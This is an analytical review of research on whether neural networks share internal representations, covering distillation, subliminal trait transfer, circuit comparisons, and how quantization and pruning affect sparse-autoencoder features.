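A separate theorem in the appendix covers two networks trained independently on samples from the same source. It assumes that training aligns each layer's main weight directions with the main directions of its inputs, which the paper describes as an open problem for broad classes of networks. It also assumes that when the two networks have matching directions in one layer, the next layer receives similar inputs in both.

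Renumbering neurons can break this second assumption. If two networks are identical, shuffling the first layer's neurons in one of them, along with their connections, doesn't change the function it computes, and the two networks' first-layer directions still match. But the second layer of the shuffled network now receives its inputs in a different order, so the directions in its weights no longer match those in the other network.

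### A test that would decide it

The same shuffling is also a useful control for the fine-tuned collections. In the example with the base rows (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0), suppose we put each copy's three inputs in a random order and move the preceding neurons to match. Each copy still computes what it did before, but the large entries now fall on different axes, so the best single direction covers about a third of the variance instead of 99.8%. If shuffling also destroyed the shared directions of the 500 vision transformers, those directions would depend on the neuron numbering that the models inherited from their base.

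Neurons in independently trained networks have no common order, so a fair test has to match them before compressing the networks. The test would need many networks with the same architecture and different random starts, some trained on the same data and others on different data. Researchers should also match untrained networks, because matching can itself create agreement. They should then compare the shared directions with random subspaces of the same size and with each network's own best directions. With 16 directions out of 768, a random subspace would cover about 2% of the variance. If the hypothesis is right, the 16 shared directions will cover nearly as much variance as each network's own best 16, even in networks that weren't used to find the shared directions.

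The claim about new tasks also needs a comparison with random subspaces. Kaushik and colleagues kept the shared directions of a vision transformer fixed and trained only about 10,000 coefficients, instead of all 86 million weights. Accuracy was 90.1% on both CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, and a flower dataset, while full training reached 92.8% and 98.8%. But an earlier method, VeRA, adapts models using fixed random matrices and a few trained scaling factors. Good results with few trainable numbers therefore don't show that the shared directions are special, unless random ones do clearly worse.

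## What a distilled student keeps of its teacher

If networks that behave alike must also be alike inside, a distilled student should rebuild its teacher's representations and circuits, even though it learns only from the teacher's outputs. Theory supports this when the outputs match exactly, but not when they are only close. The experiments are limited as evidence because the most closely studied student started with copies of its teacher's layers.

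### What the loss rewards

For a single input, the standard distillation loss is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log₂( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) is the probability that the teacher gives to label y, q(y) is the student's, and the sum runs over all labels. Training lowers the average of this number over many inputs. It is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it measures how many extra bits it takes to encode labels drawn from the teacher's probabilities with a code based on the student's. It is zero only if the two agree on every label.

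In the earlier example, the teacher rates a picture 70% dog, 25% wolf and 5% cat. If a student swaps the wolf and cat probabilities, training on the label "dog" alone would not penalise the swap, but training to match the teacher's probabilities would, because the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.46 bits. The probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers therefore contain some information about which inputs it treats as similar.

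This information has less effect on the student as the teacher grows more confident, because training weights each label by its probability. Engineers often compensate by dividing both networks' logits (the scores that a network converts into probabilities) by a temperature T before comparing the networks' predictions. At T = 4, probabilities of 99%, 0.9% and 0.1% become 67%, 21% and 12%.

### When the outputs match exactly

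Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied networks in which the probability of label y for input x is proportional to

exp( f(x) · g(y) )

Here f(x) is the network's final representation of the input, and g(y) is the label's vector. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, with tokens as the labels, and so do many image classifiers.

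If two such networks give the same probabilities for every input and label, their final representations are equal up to an invertible linear map, by an established theorem. Equal probabilities imply equal differences between logits, so f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) is the same in both networks for every label y, where y₀ is a fixed reference label. If f(x) has m dimensions, m of these differences give m linear equations that determine f(x). Solving them in both networks gives f(x) = A f′(x), with the same matrix A for every input.

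The theorem requires the two representations to have the same number of dimensions. It also requires the vectors to span all of those dimensions, which takes more labels than dimensions. GPT-2 has more than enough labels, with about 50,000 tokens for 768 dimensions.

So a network's outputs can determine something about its internals, but the theorem covers only the final representation. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to earlier layers as an open problem. A linear map can also change which inputs are neighbours, as stretching the rectangle of dogs and trucks did.

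### When the outputs nearly match

No student matches its teacher exactly, and the guarantee can fail badly even when the mismatch is small. For example, one network could represent trucks, cars, dogs and cats as four points on a circle, in that order, so trucks are opposite dogs. A second network could use the order truck, dog, car, cat, so trucks are opposite cars. Both circles have a radius of 1, and each label's vector has a length of 10 and points towards that label's point.

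Both networks give the right label a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between their outputs is only 0.0007 bits. The outputs differ only in the relative probabilities of the wrong labels, which are all extremely unlikely. But no linear map turns one network's representation into the other's, because linear maps keep opposite points opposite.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that this can happen at any level of KL divergence above zero. In a numerical example, they lengthened the label vectors until the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average CCA score (1 means equal up to a linear map) stayed at or below 0.001.

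They also looked for the effect in trained networks. Two classifiers trained on the same small photographs had almost equal losses, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The CCA score between their representations was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because the two classifiers' outputs weren't close (the KL divergence between them was above 1). The representations also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for each class to be near all the classes it resembles. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar representations.

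### Concepts hidden in small probabilities

A different loss gives a better guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues compared logits directly. If d² is the average squared distance between the two networks' logits, then

CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (m · μ)

where m is again the number of dimensions and μ is the variance of one network's logits along the weakest of their m main directions. Close logits therefore force similar final representations.

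d² is at most the KL divergence times 4 (ln τ)² / τ, where τ is the smallest probability that either network assigns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Even for a divergence of 0.01, the bound on d² is more than 200,000, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether this matters using generated pictures of birds from 33 classes. Each picture also had one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. They trained a teacher to encode both the class and the attribute in a ten-dimensional final representation, then trained students only on the teacher's class outputs. They then checked whether a linear classifier could predict the attribute from each student's final representation.

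| Network | Accuracy on class | Accuracy on attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained with KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% |

Guessing the attribute would be right 3% of the time. The student trained with KL divergence did slightly better than its teacher at the task but had lost nearly all of the teacher's second set of concepts, at least in the layer tested. A student's performance on the task is therefore weak evidence that it represents the same concepts as its teacher.

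Two details limit how far this result extends to ordinary distillation. The students trained on logits also ended with a lower KL divergence than the student trained to minimise it, so part of the difference may come from how well the optimiser worked. The paper's KL loss also has no temperature. A high temperature gives small probabilities more weight in the loss, and in the limit the loss becomes proportional to the squared distance between logits. In the example with the circles, a temperature of 10 raises the divergence from 0.0007 to 0.18 bits. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models.

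### GPT-2 and its six-layer student

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million weights) with its student DistilGPT-2 (six layers, 82 million weights) to see what distillation does to circuits. The main task was to continue a number sequence buried in text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They measured performance by how far the logit of the correct next number exceeded that of the last number in the prompt. The average gap was 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2.

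They then disabled one component at a time by replacing its activations with averages from corrupted prompts, and kept the components that reduced the gap by at least 20% when disabled. Both circuits contained an attention head that detects the numbers, one that moves them to the end of the prompt, and a successor head, which helps produce the next number.

| Disabled head | Drop in GPT-2 | Drop in DistilGPT-2 |
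|---|---|---|
| Number detection | 33% (2.0 points) | 88% (3.3 points) |
| Number moving | 42% (2.5 points) | 73% (2.7 points) |
| Successor | 35% (2.1 points) | 78% (2.9 points) |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on fewer components and lacks the teacher's backups. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the student starts from a smaller gap. In absolute terms, disabling the head that moves numbers reduces both models' performance by almost the same amount.

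The student also seems to have merged some of the teacher's components. Besides attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. One of the student's blocks resembled two consecutive blocks in the teacher, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. The student had no counterpart to a teacher head that attends to repeated words or to a feed-forward block that had slightly worsened the teacher's answers.

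Two other students were also more fragile than their teachers. Disabling a component reduced performance by 6.3% on average in BERT and 16.9% in its student DistilBERT. For Llama-3.1-8B and its student Minitron, which has half as many layers, the averages were 0.8% and 2.2%. Minitron did the task about as well as its teacher, so poor performance can't explain its fragility. However, a network with half the layers has half as many components to do the same work, so one would expect the average damage to roughly double. It grew by a factor of 2.6 for Llama, 2.7 for BERT and 4 for GPT-2. Measuring how much of the extra increase comes from distillation would require comparing the students with equally small networks trained without a teacher.

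### An alignment score that is hard to fail

Haskins and Adams also wanted a way to compare circuits automatically. Their alignment score pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component and then averages

S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

over all pairs. S is the similarity of the two components' activations, and I_T and I_S are their importance to the task, on a scale where the most important component in each model scores 1. On the number task, the score was 0.98 for the Llama pair, 0.95 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.89 for the BERT pair.

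These numbers are less impressive beside the scores of other comparisons. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student and have different kinds of architecture, scored 0.77. Since the term in brackets is never above 1, the average similarity between their paired components must have been at least 0.77. Picking the best match for every component raises the similarity, much as picking the best pair of layers inflates CKA. Most components also matter little to any one task, and two unimportant components count as fully matched in importance.

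The score was also 0.92 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on indirect object identification, a task that the student, DistilGPT-2, can't do. In this task, which Gupta and colleagues used, the model must name Mary as the person to whom John hands a drink. Because the score can be this high when the student lacks the ability, a high score is weak evidence that the student has the teacher's mechanism.

### A lost mechanism and a surviving one

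Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, studied the same two models and found a similar mismatch with CKA. They ran both models on 1,000 children's stories and compared each student layer with the teacher layer at the same relative depth. Mean CKA was 0.921. It was almost exactly 1 in the earliest layers and 0.79 in the latest.

On sentences like the one about Mary and John, however, accuracy fell from 94.8% in the teacher to 35.2% in the student. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the student was biased towards the wrong one. It may tend to pick the name that appears twice, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test this. None of the student heads most similar to GPT-2's name-copying heads singled out the correct name.

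The CKA scores averaged activations over all the words of ordinary stories, while accuracy tested the last word of a special kind of sentence. A failure at that word could barely affect the CKA scores, so a student can lose a particular skill and still score as highly similar to its teacher on typical text.

The student also kept a mechanism for predicting a later year. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should prefer endings above 32. The student's accuracy was 87.3%, and the teacher's was 94.0%. In the teacher, GPT-2, head 1 of layer 9 (counting from 0) attends to the digits that the answer must exceed. In the student, head 1 of layer 4 does this, and the two heads' attention patterns have an average correlation of 0.945.

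Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's smaller depth. That is plausible, since the mechanism for names has more stages. But two circuits in one pair of models are too few to establish a rule, and both depend on the teacher's late layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also verified only part of the surviving circuit, since matching attention patterns don't show that the whole computation is the same.

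The student lost the ability along with the mechanism, so this result doesn't show that networks can behave identically with different internals. The two models also behaved differently in general. The student's perplexity was 52% higher on the children's stories and 49% higher on Wikipedia text, which corresponds to about 0.6 more bits per token.

### Layers that the student inherited

The similarities between the two models are no better evidence for convergence. As Faumi and Sumanathilaka state, the student started with weights copied from every other layer of GPT-2. Its makers then trained it on a mixture of ordinary text prediction and distillation. The nearly perfect CKA in the earliest layers may therefore mean only that training changed those layers little.

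The numbering of the heads points the same way. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so if the student had learned its heads from scratch, a matching pair would share a number only about one time in twelve. The three pairs that Haskins and Adams matched on the number task all share one:

- The heads that detect numbers are head 4 in teacher layer 4 and student layer 2.
- The heads that move numbers are head 11 in teacher layer 7 and student layer 3.
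- The successor heads are head 1 in teacher layer 9 and student layer 4, the same pair that compares years.

The simplest explanation is that these student heads inherited their weights from the teacher's heads. When a mechanism "moves" from layer 9 to layer 4, its weights have probably kept their relative position in a network with fewer layers. On the task with names, the teacher and student heads that attend to the previous token also have the same head number and almost identical attention patterns. Three other matched pairs on that task do not, including the heads that should copy the name, which matched only loosely.

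A copied head may not keep working, though. Two of the teacher's name-copying heads are in layer 9. If the student received that layer, it started with both heads but lost their function, perhaps because they depend on signals from layers the student didn't receive.

Minitron also inherited weights from its teacher. Its makers removed 16 of Llama's 32 layers and trained the rest on the teacher's outputs. We would therefore expect that pair's high alignment score even if distillation transferred no mechanisms.

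A fair test of convergence would train students with the same loss but from several random initializations. If these students also developed a successor head and a head for comparing years, the task or the teacher's outputs would have produced those heads. Comparing the students with networks trained only on text would separate the two causes.

### Students of reasoning models

Distillation now often means training a student on text the teacher has written, including its step-by-step reasoning. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) studied the effects of this training using a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. They found features for self-reflection and checking calculations. They also found feature directions unique to the distilled models, which they could use to make a model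 overthink or reason briefly and incisively.

Steering changed the behaviour, so these directions influence it rather than just accompany it. They show that distillation can add structure to a student, whereas much of what DistilGPT-2 shares with GPT-2 was there from the start. But a direction the student learned by imitating a teacher's text need not resemble anything inside the teacher. *ReJump* (2025) reports that distilled models adopt their teachers' habits of exploring alternatives and verifying steps, but it analysed the written reasoning, so these shared habits need not reflect similar internals either. It also found that models with similar final scores can reason quite differently.

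### Training the student on the circuit itself

If outputs constrain a student's internals only weakly, one can add the internals to the loss. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) did this with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model as the teacher and versions with 1 and 3 billion weights as students. In one object-tracking task, the model read, for example, which box held the keys and which held the phone, then had to name the contents of one box. Earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible for this.

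They paired student heads with teacher heads by disabling each one and matching those with a similar effect on accuracy. The new loss was

task loss + λ · Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum runs over the paired heads and λ sets how much their similarity counts. Training changed only the student's circuit heads. The table gives results for the smaller student, with similarity and attention measured on prompts that it hadn't trained on.

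| Student | Accuracy | CKA with paired teacher heads | Attention to the correct object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Trained on outputs only | 73% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Trained on outputs and paired heads | 77% | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Training on outputs improved the answers but barely made the paired heads more similar. Before training, they were only slightly more similar than heads that weren't partners, which had CKA scores of 0.30 to 0.35.

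The new loss rewards CKA, so CKA was bound to rise. The attention column is more informative, because the loss didn't include attention. Wadhwa and colleagues also measured how much each head causally contributed to the answer. The rank correlation between paired student and teacher heads was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on outputs and 0.55 with the new loss.

The choice of heads mattered too. When Wadhwa and colleagues paired them at random, the student's accuracy fell to 58%, below where it had started. Aligning whole layers instead of single heads gave 74%. So a student can benefit from adopting more of its teacher's mechanism, but improving its outputs doesn't guarantee that it will. The method works only if someone has already found the circuit and the student has a weak version of the ability.

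### Traits that pass through numbers

Subliminal learning gives stronger evidence that a common origin matters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher that has learned to favour an animal, such as owls, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any reference to the animal and train a student on the rest. The student then tends to favour owls too, but Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when the teacher and student were initialised independently.

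Their explanation is mathematical, and a simplified version shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its preference. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that change with Δ is the same multiple of

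‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the input, the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it usually moves partly along it. This includes inputs made up entirely of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, Δ has no special meaning for it and the argument fails.

Later studies explained part of the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the student learns a direction in its activations that aligns with the one causing the teacher's bias. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the effect comes from a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have predicted different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likens the teacher to a random network that turns its bias into arbitrary changes in the numbers. It concludes that teacher and student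 must start alike, because only a student with matching internal structures could recover the bias from those changes.

Tang and colleagues showed that this conclusion is too strong. They trained students on the teachers' numbers, using Pythia and OLMo models that differed in initial random weights, training data or both. The table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control student did. The median gain is for those students only, in percentage points of probability.

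| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training data only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

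Transfer exceeded chance in every row, so a common starting point isn't necessary, but it makes a very large difference. Most of the effect depends on details specific to one set of weights. If all capable networks linked owls and numbers in the same way, one network's numbers should influence another network about as much as they influence its own copies, and they don't. The same caution applies to the 500 vision transformers, whose common directions may come from a common base model.

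Transfer seems to depend on the teacher and student sharing the weights of the finished model. Sharing only the initial random weights gave far less transfer than sharing the whole model, and in OLMo it gave less than sharing only the training data. Even with identical weights, transfer through numbers was weak when Tang and colleagues took both teacher and student from the same early snapshot of Pythia's training, although the teachers had learned their preferences almost perfectly.

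The weaker transfer between different models could reflect some shared structure. In Pythia, much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Random sequences with the same frequencies kept 40–92% of the transfer between copies of one Pythia model, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Similar training text could give different models some of the same associations between numbers and words. Ordinary text can carry more hints than numbers, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer across models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of topics.

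In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of training on numbers. Preferences then passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same one, which seems to support universal structure. However, those probabilities include the teacher's probability for the animal's name, so the student can learn the preference directly, even if the name never appears in the text. When the student learned from only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer between copies of one model. In a similar test from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, almost none of the transfer remained.

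## What rounding or removing weights does to internal features

Rounding or removing weights changes an existing network directly, so researchers can track what happens to each feature. Distillation trains a new network, so comparing student and teacher mixes the effects of compression with those of training. If compression exposes a network's essential structure, the features its behaviour depends on should survive best, and separately trained networks should become more alike as they are compressed. So far the evidence shows mainly that strong signals survive, and very few studies have tested whether networks become more alike.

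### Reading both models with one dictionary

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, followed individual features through rounding in two language models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. The test has four steps:

1. Run the original model and the rounded model on the same text, up to 500,000 tokens.
2. Read the activations of one layer in both models with the same sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learned its features from the original model.
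3. For each feature, correlate its activity in the original model with its activity in the rounded one, token by token.
4. Count the feature as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9, as degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged if it is lower.

The SAE, the text and the layer stay the same, so only the change in the weights can lower a correlation. The test covered the 7,144 features in Gemma and 5,688 in Pythia that fired on more than one token in a thousand.

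| Bits per weight | Gemma features surviving | Change in Gemma's perplexity | Pythia features surviving | Change in Pythia's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

Most of the features that failed at 6 bits were degraded but not lost. In Gemma, none of them had a correlation below 0.5. The percentages also depend on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features pass a cutoff of 0.8, but only 44% pass one of 0.95.

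At 7 bits, nearly a fifth of Gemma's features fell below the cutoff while its perplexity improved. Someone choosing a precision by perplexity alone would have preferred the 7-bit model to the original. However, the original model's perplexity was oddly high at 459, compared with about 68 for Pythia-70M, which has about a thirtieth as many weights. Duan had split the text into short separate blocks, which raises perplexity. With longer overlapping windows, the original still scored 46, and perplexity still improved by 6.5% at 7 bits. When a model predicts a text this badly, a small gain may be an accident of the evaluation.

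Pythia shows the same mismatch, but a smaller one. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by 2.3%, or about 0.03 bits per token, while 14% of its features fell below the cutoff.

### Strong signals resist noise

Rounding changes each weight slightly, and the errors add up to something like random noise in the activations. If this noise is unrelated to a feature's own activity, the correlation before and after rounding is

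r = 1 / √(1 + (N/S)²)

where S is the normal variation in the feature's activity and N is the size of the noise (both as standard deviations). A feature passes the 0.9 cutoff as long as the noise is less than about half its normal variation.

Removing a bit doubles the spacing of the grid, and so roughly doubles the noise. If the noise at 8 bits is a tenth of a feature's normal variation, the formula gives correlations of 0.995, 0.98, 0.93, 0.78 and 0.53 at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bits. Duan measured averages of 0.97, 0.94, 0.89, 0.76 and 0.49 in Gemma. The formula is only a rough guide, because real features differ in strength and an SAE sets weak activity to zero, but it accounts for the gradual decline without reference to what the features mean. At 6 bits, a feature three times as strong would have a correlation of 0.99, and one a third as strong would have 0.64. Rounding would therefore preserve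 a strong feature for commas while losing a weak feature for something important.

Duan also found that signal strength was a good predictor of which features would survive at 6 bits. A simple statistical model predicted survival from four measurements of the original network, including how often and how strongly each feature fired. Given one feature that survived and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time in Pythia and 97% in Gemma. The best single predictor was peak activation, the highest value a feature reached on any token. In Gemma, 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter.

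Pruning and rounding mostly affect the same features. Duan set the smallest weights, about a sixth of the total, to zero, which raised perplexity roughly as much as rounding to 6 bits did. The overlap score is the number of features that both methods pushed below the cutoff divided by the number that at least one did. It was 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma, while unrelated damage would have given about 0.24 and 0.37. Gemma's score is about as high as it could be, since pruning affected 61% of the features and rounding 49%, and pruning blurred nearly every feature that rounding did.

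Pruning, like rounding, introduces errors into the activations, and weak features are vulnerable to errors of any kind. The agreement between the two methods therefore may not mean that they expose a common core. A good control would be to add random noise of the same overall size to the weights. If the same features failed again, that would suggest they fail only because their signals are weak.

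### Whether the survivors matter more

To find out whether the surviving features are essential, one has to delete them and see how the output changes. Duan leaves such tests to later work, but Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*, 2026) ran one on three language models with one to two billion weights.

They trained a new SAE on each pruned model instead of reusing the old one. They counted a feature as surviving if its direction in the old dictionary and a direction in the new one were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They then took the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, deleted each in turn, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the average change was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. Across six comparisons,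 the largest difference between the two groups was 1.2%.

Borobia and colleagues conclude that a feature's survival doesn't predict its causal importance. Their test is weak evidence for this because it deletes a feature by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. In Gemma 3, the reconstruction misses over a third of the variance even with every feature present, so the replacement alone should disturb the output considerably. Each reconstruction also combines 64 active features, so removing one should add little to that disturbance. The nearly identical numbers may therefore mostly reflect the reconstruction error that all the measurements share. Subtracting the effect of the complete reconstruction would show what each feature contributes.

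Neither study gives a reason to think that the features that survive compression are the essential ones. There is some reason to doubt it, since Li and colleagues deleted the strongest directions in OLMo-2 7B and found them dispensable.

### Rare features

In the pruning study, rare features survived much better than common ones. Borobia and colleagues divided the features into five groups by how often they fired. When they removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the features in the rarest group survived, compared with only 15% in the most common group. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell with each step from the rarest group to the most common. They suggest that pruning works as a kind of feature selection, which destroys generic features and preserves specialised ones.

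A simpler explanation may be the way the SAEs were initialised. SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts share few features, and here only 1–4% matched. The comparisons between original and lightly pruned models, where 50–80% matched, appear to use SAEs with the same random start. A rare feature receives few training updates, so its direction may stay close to its starting value. Two SAEs with the same starting values would then agree on their rare features regardless of how pruning had changed the model. Repeating the comparison with a different random start for each SAE would test this.

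Duan avoids this problem by using a single SAE, and also found that features that fire often are more vulnerable. This effect was modest compared with that of peak activation, and it may come from how SAEs work. A feature is exactly zero on most tokens, and slight noise usually leaves it there. If a feature fires weakly on many tokens, noise has more chances to change its activity. The two studies therefore agree on the direction of the effect, but this doesn't show that compression favours specialised knowledge.

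### Could the frozen dictionary be wrong?

A frozen SAE reads each feature along a fixed direction. If compression rotated the whole representation, the SAE would misread the features even if they were intact. Suppose two features vary independently and equally strongly, and compression rotates the representation by 45 degrees. The SAE's reading of each feature becomes an even mixture of both, and its correlation with the original reading falls to 0.71. A new SAE could still separate the two features perfectly. In this example the correlation is the cosine of the angle, so a rotation of more than 26 degrees brings it below the 0.9 cutoff.

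This objection is weaker for simple rounding than for methods that retrain the network. The later layers of a rounded model are rounded copies of the original layers, and no training has adapted them to new directions. A rotation large enough to make the SAE's output misleading would probably disrupt those layers too.

Comparing the original SAE with one retrained on the compressed model gives some idea of how much the original misses. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, a method that scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. On the main activations of Gemma's layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model, and a newly trained one explained 88.3%. For the output of the feed-forward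 block, the figures were 63% and 75%. Even on that output, the original SAE did better on a test of changing a single attribute of a city or a person without changing others. The new SAE may have been a poorer one, but these results don't suggest that a large rotation had hidden the old features.

However, reconstructing activations well is much easier than having each feature fire on the same tokens as before. Borobia and colleagues applied an existing SAE to Gemma 3 after Wanda had removed half of the model's weights. The SAE missed only 2.4% of the variance, compared with 1.1% in the original model. Yet the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so it could hardly predict text. The SAE may have still reconstructed the activations well because a few directions account for most of the variance.

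*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, most quantization methods, and pruning up to half of the weights, largely preserved the match between the model's activations and recorded brain activity. Such comparisons usually fit a new linear map for each model, and the map can compensate for a rotation of the activations, so they may miss changes that a frozen SAE detects.

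One could measure the effect of rotation by using part of the text to find the rotation that best maps the compressed model's activations onto the original's, then applying it to the activations from the rest of the text before passing them to the frozen SAE. Features that recovered would have been rotated but otherwise intact, while the rest would have lost information or changed in a way that no rotation can undo.

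### Unchanged neurons, detectable precision

Neuron counts suggest that rounding has little effect. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared language models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They counted "dead" neurons, whose activations stay near zero throughout a dataset. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, the share was 23.35% at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 and 23.43% at 4. The match between the models' confidence and accuracy also changed little in most cases. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to an answer varied more, rising from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 at 4 bits and falling from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B.

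Singh and Sajjad found no drastic change that would discourage the use of quantization. This is compatible with the feature results, because a count of dead neurons doesn't show whether the live ones still fire on the same inputs. Duan also used the simplest rounding scheme, with evenly spaced levels, while Singh and Sajjad used a 4-bit format designed for neural networks and tested mostly larger models. The low survival rates at 4 bits may therefore overstate the damage in models that people actually use.

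A more sensitive measurement shows that rounding clearly changes a model's activations even where its output looks unchanged. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) trained a linear classifier to tell from a model's activations whether its weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They used four models with 8 to 32 billion weights and gave every version the same prompts. Before the first rounded layer, accuracy was at chance, 33%. Immediately after it, accuracy on the prompt's last token rose to nearly 100%, and it stayed above 80% through the final layers. When the classifier used the models' text instead of their activations, its accuracy was just under 40%.

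The trace is mostly in the direction of the activations. Direction alone worked as well as the full activations, whereas overall size alone gave at most about 60% accuracy. Izawa and colleagues also trained models to name their own precision. The models learned to do this from their internal states, but failed when the rounding method was not one used in training. They failed even when the only change was how many weights shared a scale, so each method apparently leaves its own trace.

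The result shows that compression can add something specific to the method, which counts against the view that compression only removes incidental detail and leaves a common core. But a detectable trace doesn't necessarily damage features. If rounding added the same small vector to every activation, a classifier could identify the precision perfectly, yet for any feature computed linearly from the activations, the values before and after rounding would still have a correlation of exactly 1.

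### Rechecking findings on the compressed model

Researchers usually study features in a full-precision model, while users often run a quantized copy. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that responds to attempts at fraud and builds an alarm that goes off when the feature's activation exceeds some threshold. After rounding, the feature may respond more weakly to fraud or start responding to unrelated text, even if the model's perplexity is unchanged, so the auditor needs to test the alarm again on the compressed model. Circuits also need retesting, since Gupta and colleagues found that other components can keep damage to attention heads from showing in the output.

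Duan's results suggest starting with features that have low peak activation, because they are the most likely to have changed. Running the original and compressed models on the same text and comparing the features that matter takes little effort. If the original finding involved changing a feature to alter the model's behaviour, one should also repeat that intervention, because a correlation can't show whether the intervention still works.

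Rounding can also change explanations of single decisions. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared maps of the image regions that influenced a classifier's decision before and after rounding to 4 bits. With one common mapping method, the correlation between the maps was 0.98 for DenseNet-161 but only 0.28 for MobileNet-V2, so the need to recheck explanations after rounding depends heavily on architecture. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found that quantized language models gave, on average, less faithful accounts of which input words mattered, with larger declines in smaller models. No quantization method was consistently best.

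### Subnetworks and their starting weights

Researchers had earlier asked whether pruning uncovers a special subnetwork. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained again. The smaller network, which they called a winning ticket, could match the accuracy of the full one. But when they gave the same pattern of connections new random starting weights, it lost its advantage. In their convolutional networks, it did no better than a random pattern of the same size.

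Other researchers then asked whether tickets transfer between tasks. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, instead compared the tickets that different training runs produced. In small image networks, the weights kept in different runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance, even when the runs began with the same weights. Overlap rose above chance when Grosse and Backes also fixed some of the randomness in training, even between networks trained on different datasets. This suggests the overlap came partly from a common start and not from the task.

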